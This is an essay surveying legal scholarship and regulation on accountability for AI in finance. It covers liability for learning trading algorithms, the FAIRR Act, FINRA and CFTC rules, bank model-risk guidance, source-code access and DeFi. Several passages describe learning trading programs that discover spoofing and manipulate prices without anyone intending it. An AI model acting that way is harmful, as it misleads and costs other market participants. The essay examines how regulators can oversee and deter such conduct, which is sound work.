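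Better explanations would not solve the legal problem either, because an investigator might work out exactly how a program learned to spoof and still find nobody who intended it. Transparency could still help with the test Fletcher prefers. Records of what the program did, and of how it behaves without its large cancelled orders, would be useful evidence that it moved the price.

### Supervision, negligence and rules in advance

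Other scholars have looked for ways to hold firms responsible without treating every harmful trade as manipulation. Gregory Scopino, writing about futures markets in 2015, turned to claims for failure to supervise. The CFTC already requires registered firms to supervise their business diligently, so it could charge a firm with neglecting to control its algorithm without proving that anyone meant to manipulate a price. This approach needs no new statute, but it does not cover trading firms that have no duty to register. It also leaves open what diligent supervision of a learning program would involve.

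Yesha Yadav was more pessimistic about liability in general. In *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets*, Yadav (2016) found that automated trading strains intent, negligence and strict liability alike. Intent is missing when a program does something its designers did not plan. Negligence requires a standard of reasonable care, which is difficult to set for programs that react to one another within a fraction of a second. Strict liability needs no such standard because a firm pays for damage however careful it was, but firms may then have to pay for errors they could not have prevented. Fletcher's remedy is closest to strict liability and has the same problem, unless she allows a defence for firms that took care.

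European law offers a partial test of her idea. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, a regulator can impose civil penalties for trading that gives false signals or produces an artificial price, without proving intent. Traders can defend themselves by showing a legitimate reason and compliance with accepted market practice. Yet Azzutti (2022), in *AI-driven Market Manipulation and Limits of the EU law enforcement regime*, found many shortcomings in how the EU deals with manipulation by AI. He too reasoned from deterrence and recommended a "harm-centric" definition, but he thought enforcement also had to change. He proposed several layers of liability and "bounty-hunters", private parties who would help regulators catch manipulators. The bounties look more useful given the benchmark experiment, where the other traders had no reason of their own to complain.

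Rules could also apply before an algorithm causes damage. The EU's AI Act, which places heavier duties on riskier uses of AI, is one possible model. A regulator might, for instance, require more testing for a program that learns while it trades than for one that follows a few fixed rules.

Rauterberg expects regulation to move in this direction. He thinks manipulation law fits learning algorithms badly because it combines severe sanctions with a heavy burden of proof. He would rely more on supervision and on lighter sanctions that are easier to impose, and he wants regulators to focus less on intent and more on market quality. This is compatible with Fletcher's reasoning about deterrence, since a small penalty that firms expect to pay can deter as well as a large one they expect to avoid. Mistakes would also do less harm, because a mistaken order to fix its controls doesn't seriously damage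 a firm the way being wrongly called a manipulator does.

On the evidence so far, failure to take reasonable care seems a better basis for liability than harm alone when programs learn to manipulate by accident, because developers can often anticipate the danger. Cartea and colleagues derived conditions for spoofing that they describe as simple to implement and interpret, so a firm could check for them before it starts trading. It could also penalise the program during training for patterns that look like spoofing, or keep an algorithm that trades in a market from profiting on contracts tied to that market's prices. The harder case is a firm that takes every reasonable precaution and still causes harm. Fletcher's principle would make the firm liable, while under a negligence rule the people it harmed would bear the loss.

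### Moves in Congress and at FINRA

U.S. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Republican, have tried to write something close to this into securities law. They introduced the *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (FAIRR Act) in December 2023. Rauterberg says his group's research partly inspired it.

The bill addressed several questions that Fletcher's principle leaves open. Anyone who "directly or indirectly" deploys an AI model, or causes someone else to deploy it, would be liable. The law would treat that person as having the required state of mind for whatever the model did, as though he or she had done it directly. It would be a defence that the person had taken reasonable steps to prevent the conduct and its outcome, for example by enforcing written policies designed to prevent violations. Developers would also remain open to civil claims over defective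 design, and no contract could waive those claims.

Rauterberg reads this as replacing scienter with something close to negligence. The clause moves a long way towards Fletcher's position on intent but does not adopt her test of harm. A regulator would still have to prove the other elements of the offence, including a manipulative act, which may be difficult when each of the algorithm's trades is real. The clause also covered only the federal securities laws, so a program that spoofed oil or Treasury futures would have stayed under the commodities statute, where the intent to cancel would still matter.

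The 2023 bill lapsed without becoming law. Warner and Kennedy tried again with the U.S. Senate's *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2026), which went to the banking committee on 6 August 2026. The new version seems to put more weight on controls. According to PRIA's *FAIRR Act*, a summary from a service that tracks legislation, the SEC would have 180 days to write rules on how brokers, dealers, companies that issue securities and others govern their use of AI. The rules would cover testing, monitoring, human oversight and limits on what the systems may do. PRIA also describes a provision stating that using AI does not excuse a firm from securities law. That is weaker than the 2023 clause, because a firm can be subject to a law that requires intent and still avoid liability if nobody had that intent.

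Before Fletcher wrote, FINRA had already prohibited one kind of conduct without requiring proof of intent. Since 2016, its rules have barred brokerage firms from frequently engaging in particular patterns of disruptive trading. In one pattern, a trader enters several orders on one side of the market, supply or demand shifts, and the trader completes a trade on the other side and then cancels the original orders. Because the rule defines the violation by this sequence of events, it applies as easily to a learning program as to a person, and FINRA does not have to prove that the price was artificial. But the rule covers only patterns that someone has already identified, and a program that learns from its results may find others.

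## Holding AI accountable in finance, and the work since

Manipulation is one of several things that can go wrong when a financial firm relies on AI. A lender's program may reject good borrowers, and a bank's may underestimate the bank's potential losses. *The Future of AI Accountability in the Financial Markets* (Fletcher and Le, 2022) examined how US regulators deal with AI used for lending, estimating losses and trading. Michelle M. Le, a Duke law graduate, was then an associate at the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges.

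They use "holding AI accountable" to mean holding its developers, or the firms that deploy it, accountable for what it does. The law does not recognise a program as a person, so they think blaming the program makes no more sense than blaming a telephone. They write only about what regulators can do and leave lawsuits by injured customers and investors for others to explore. They call the article preliminary. Most of it surveys existing rules, and the recommendations at the end are brief.

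### Opaque programs and unreliable data

Fletcher and Le begin with the black box problem, the difficulty of explaining or predicting what a learning program does. This makes it hard for regulators to check beforehand what the program will do. If it later causes harm, prosecutors will struggle to show that anyone intended the harm, a problem Fletcher wrote about in 2021.

It causes trouble in lending too, where the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives people who are refused credit a right to know why. A traditional lender could tell an applicant that her debts were too high for her income. Upstart, which supplies lending software to banks, uses a model with 1,500 variables, so a refusal may have no single reason. Upstart's system writes the required notices automatically, but a list of the most influential variables might still not show the applicant what she would have to change.

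Fletcher and Le call the other problem data dependency. If a bank discriminated in the past, a program trained on its old decisions may continue to discriminate even without data on applicants' race, because other information, such as an address, can stand in for it. They do not conclude that lenders should avoid AI. The same programs can use rent payments and other records that banks used to ignore, which helps people with no credit history, many of whom belong to minorities.

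In trading, the past may be a poor guide. A program trained on ten calm years has little data on crashes and may underestimate the risk of one. Many programs may also make the same mistake together, and Fletcher and Le describe two ways this herding can happen. Programs with similar designs and information may reach the same conclusion at the same moment, or programs with different designs may copy one another's decisions without checking whether the first one was sound.

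For example, ten funds might own the same share. One fund's program sells if the price falls 3% in an hour, the next sells at 4%, and so on. A single large sale that pushes the price down 3% could set off all ten in turn, although nothing has happened to the company.

Fletcher and Le's real-world example is the Flash Crash of May 2010, when the US stock market lost nearly 1,000 points and recovered within about an hour. It is limited evidence about programs that learn, because the official investigation focused on a program that followed a simple preset rule, selling futures at a fixed share of recent trading volume whatever the price. The crash shows that fast automated selling is dangerous, but it doesn't show that learning makes herding worse. For that claim, Fletcher and Le rely mainly on other legal scholars' reasoning.

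Their definition of accountability also fits herding poorly. Each of the ten programs may have done something sensible for its own fund, so a regulator who held every developer responsible for their own program would still not know whom to blame for the crash. Measures that apply to the whole market, such as an automatic pause in trading after a sharp fall, seem better suited to herding.

### Three tools regulators already have

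Bank supervisors dealt with complicated models long before the recent growth of AI. In 2011 the Federal Reserve issued guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank will lose money because a model is wrong or misused. It advised banks to apply "effective challenge" to their models, which included testing the design's logic, validating the data and trying the model on a range of inputs. Fletcher and Le thought machine learning had made much of this guidance obsolete, "effectively leaving AI unregulated from a prudential standpoint".

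That was too strong. A bank can compare a model's predictions with what actually happened, whatever technique the model uses. If the model predicted that 2% of loans would default and 5% did, the bank knows something is wrong even if nobody can explain how the model reached its prediction.

The regulators seem to have taken a similar view. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It keeps effective challenge and explicitly applies its principles to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. If a bank cannot usefully assess the theory behind a model, it can measure how interpretable the model is or compare it with other models.

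The 2022 complaint applies better to the newest systems. The regulators left out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Fletcher and Le would presumably have seen that as a reason to include them. Banks still have to decide for themselves which controls suit these systems. According to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), published in July by the consultancy CRA, the agencies were planning to ask the public for information about them.

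The new guidance is also not binding. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism just for departing from it. Regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

Fletcher and Le's next tool is registration, combined with continuing supervision. Under FINRA's Rule 1220, as they describe it, people at brokerage firms must pass an exam and register as securities traders if they are mainly responsible for designing or significantly changing a trading algorithm, or if they supervise it from day to day. This tells FINRA who is in charge of a program and gives it some assurance that they understand the rules. Fletcher and Le consider the framework reasonable, but they see its main weakness as requiring competence without making anyone answer for the program's failures. The rule also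 generally does not cover hedge funds that write their own algorithms, because they are not FINRA members.

They are more critical of the CFTC. In December 2020 it adopted three "risk principles" that require futures exchanges to adopt rules to prevent, detect and limit market disruptions, to put risk controls in place, and to notify the agency of significant disruptions. Broad principles can still apply when technology changes, but Fletcher and Le warn that they may be too vague to regulate anything. An exchange and the CFTC could easily disagree about whether a control was reasonable. Rostin Behnam, a commissioner who dissented, thought the principles mostly restated what exchanges were already doing.

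Regulators can also punish firms after something has gone wrong. In 2011 the SEC brought fraud charges over a quantitative investment model used by the investment group AXA Rosenberg. An error had disabled one of the model's risk controls. The group's advisers concealed the error and later fixed it in secret, and investors lost $217 million.

The other main example is Wealthfront, an automated investment adviser that the SEC charged in 2018. It offered to sell clients' losing investments so they could use the losses to reduce their taxes. US law disallows this deduction for a wash sale, in which the client buys the same investment within 30 days before or after selling it. Wealthfront had said it would watch for wash sales, but it failed to flag them in 31% of the accounts enrolled in the strategy.

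Fletcher and Le present AXA Rosenberg as intentional misuse of an algorithm and Wealthfront as an unintentional malfunction. But in both cases the SEC's charges depended on what people had told investors or hidden from them. If Wealthfront had promised nothing about wash sales, the same failure would have given the SEC much less to charge. Neither case establishes that a firm is liable just because its model is faulty.

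Fletcher and Le value enforcement because it is flexible, especially when a problem is too new for anyone to write a good rule. But firms can struggle to keep up, small ones most of all. A firm may launch a product and then be fined for something it did not know was forbidden, and a more cautious firm may never launch its product.

One of their examples from outside finance suggests a more useful penalty. The Federal Trade Commission accused Everalbum, a photo app company, of misleading users about how it used their pictures to train facial recognition. The settlement required Everalbum to delete both the data and the models it had built with the pictures. Losing a valuable model could hurt a trading firm or lender more than a fine.

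### A named person who answers for the algorithm

Fletcher and Le recommend that regulators tie each AI system to particular people who develop, test and deploy it. They call this keeping "humans in the loop", by which they mainly mean that someone at the firm would be responsible for making sure others had tested the model properly and kept it up to date. The phrase often refers instead to a person who approves a machine's decisions or can override them.

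They would start with Rule 1220. They want FINRA to make the registered person ultimately responsible for the algorithm's failings, "without the need for deliberate misconduct", and expect this to make traders "triple-check their work". The proposal is close to the liability without intent that Fletcher proposed in 2021, except that the liability would fall on an individual employee.

That raises new problems. A developer who earns $300,000 a year cannot repay a $50 million loss, so the threat would have to be a smaller fine or the end of a career. This would encourage care, but it might also lead good developers to refuse the job or insist that the firm cover any penalty. A firm could put a junior employee's name on the form while senior managers decided how much risk to take. Rule 1220 covers both the designer and the daily supervisor, who could blame each other.

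Fletcher and Le don't say what the penalty would be or whether someone who had been careful would have a defence. The 2023 FAIRR bill included a defence for people who took reasonable steps. Holding the firm responsible alongside the named person would probably work better, since the firm controls the testing budget. Fletcher and Le's definition of accountability allows this.

### Source code and the failure of Regulation AT

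Because AI depends so heavily on data, Fletcher and Le also want regulators to check the data that programs use. They point to an arrangement between Upstart and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In letters issued in 2017 and 2020, the bureau told Upstart that it did not currently intend to take action under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act over the company's use of unconventional data. In return, Upstart had to give notice before making significant changes to its model, hand over source code, test whether the model disadvantaged particular groups and report the results.

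In June 2022, a month after the article appeared, the bureau ended the arrangement early at Upstart's request. The company wanted to add many new variables to its model without waiting for the bureau to review them. Advance review slows down a firm that changes its model often. Upstart could leave because it had entered the arrangement voluntarily.

In 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT, which would have required firms that traded by algorithm to keep their source code in a repository and make it available to the CFTC and the Justice Department without a subpoena. Trading firms objected that the code was among their most valuable property and that the government might not keep it safe. J. Christopher Giancarlo, a CFTC commissioner, complained that the proposal "dramatically lowers the bar for the federal government to obtain this information".

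In 2016 the CFTC offered a narrower version that required its staff to get either a subpoena or the commissioners' approval. That did not satisfy the industry either. The agency withdrew Regulation AT in 2020 and adopted the risk principles instead.

Fletcher and Le say the demand for source code arguably doomed the rule, and they dismiss the opposition as a "knee-jerk reaction". They argue that regulators need the code to see how a program uses its data, and that checking the data without the code is "an empty exercise". They add that access to code would not be enough alone.

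The industry's concern about secrecy deserves more weight than the paper gives it. If a program profits by buying whenever the prices of two related contracts differ by two cents, a rival who learns this can buy when they differ by one cent and take the profit. But regulators already hold a lot of confidential information, and they could reduce the risk by inspecting the code at the firm's offices.

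A better objection is that the code may not reveal much. Fletcher and Le themselves note, when discussing bank supervision, that source code is hard to understand and that examining it alone does not show how a program will behave alongside other programs. A regulator would also need the numbers that a learning program adjusts during training.

It might learn more by running the program. To test for discrimination, it could submit two loan applications that are identical except for the address and compare the answers, without reading any code. Similarly, under the Federal Reserve guidance, a company that sells a model to a bank may keep the code secret, but the bank should still check the model's design and performance. Source code therefore seems useful but not strictly necessary, and is likely to help most with preset programs like Michael Coscia's.

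### Licences, self-regulation and newer technology

Fletcher and Le see promise in a licensing system modelled on the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. A firm would explain to a government agency what its AI does, how it protects clients, how much capital the firm has set aside in case the AI fails, and how the firm would respond to a failure. They admit this would be expensive and might discourage innovation, because a firm might need new approval every time it changed the AI. An AI that keeps learning is always changing, so its licence would have to cover a range of permitted behaviour instead of one fixed version.

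The cheaper alternative is to let the industry write its own standards. Fletcher and Le would use self-regulation sparingly, because it depends on insiders putting the public's interest ahead of their own. Regulators often know less about AI than the firms they oversee, but Fletcher and Le treat this as a reason to build the agencies' expertise, not to let firms regulate themselves. Their caution is in slight tension with their reliance on Rule 1220, since FINRA is itself a self-regulatory body. The difference is presumably that the SEC oversees FINRA, while nobody would be required to oversee a voluntary code.

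Finally, they want rules that can adapt to new technology. Only some of their guesses about what would come next have held up. They singled out capsule networks, a design for recognising how parts fit into a whole, which never became central to AI. They also treated generative adversarial networks, in which two programs train against each other, as the same thing as attacks that fool an AI system with misleading data. They were right to worry about such attacks, and their weak forecasts support their broader point that a rule should not depend on which technique a program uses.

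Whether the 2026 bank guidance applies depends on the type of technology a bank uses. If a bank replaced a statistical model for judging loans with an AI agent that did the same job, the agent would fall outside the guidance, even though the borrowers and the possible losses were the same. A rule based on the decision being made would treat both systems the same way.

### Work since 2022

Fletcher has also written a chapter on AI in finance for a Cambridge University Press handbook on AI and law. Its title, *The Limits of Transparency* (Fletcher, 2025), suggests that she remains sceptical of disclosure as a remedy. Duke's record first dated the chapter 2023 and now dates it 2025, but still lists it only as accepted, so it may not have been published.

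Duke University also lists four articles from 2026, including "Coordinated Retail Trading" (*William & Mary Law Review*), "Disclosure and Manipulation" and "Profiting from Prediction". The list has no summaries of these three, and nothing in their titles indicates they deal with AI.

The fourth is about decentralised finance, or DeFi, in which people trade, lend and borrow through programs on a blockchain, a shared digital record, instead of through banks and brokers. These programs, called smart contracts, carry out transactions automatically when certain conditions are met. In *Regulating DeFi Platforms*, Fletcher, Martinez and Schwarcz (2026) point out that banks and brokers also check customers' identities, keep records and give regulators a way to monitor risk. A platform that removes them may leave nobody to do this.

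The three Duke professors want regulators to make platforms build such safeguards into their design, and to hold accountable the people who build, operate and maintain the platforms. They also want countries to coordinate, because platforms operate across borders. Their argument is based on smart contracts and the loss of intermediaries, and AI plays no real part in it. But the approach is much the same as in the 2022 article, which also focused on the people behind a program.

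Their opening example is Forsage, a DeFi investment platform whose founders US prosecutors indicted in February 2023 over an alleged $340 million fraud. The founders allegedly promised guaranteed returns generated by computer code. The contracts instead used new investors' money to pay earlier ones and sent some of it to the founders. The code was open source, but investors did not realise what it did. A regulator with trained staff might have spotted the scheme, but the case is a reason not to expect too much from access to source code.

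Forsage was also less decentralised than it looked. According to Fletcher and colleagues, its founders tampered with the contracts and kept central control, so there were obvious people to charge. It would be harder to know whom to charge if a platform's developers had published its code and given up any power to change it. A regulator could require developers to build in safeguards before launch, but punishing them years later for what strangers did with the code would be harder to justify, unless the developers could have foreseen it.
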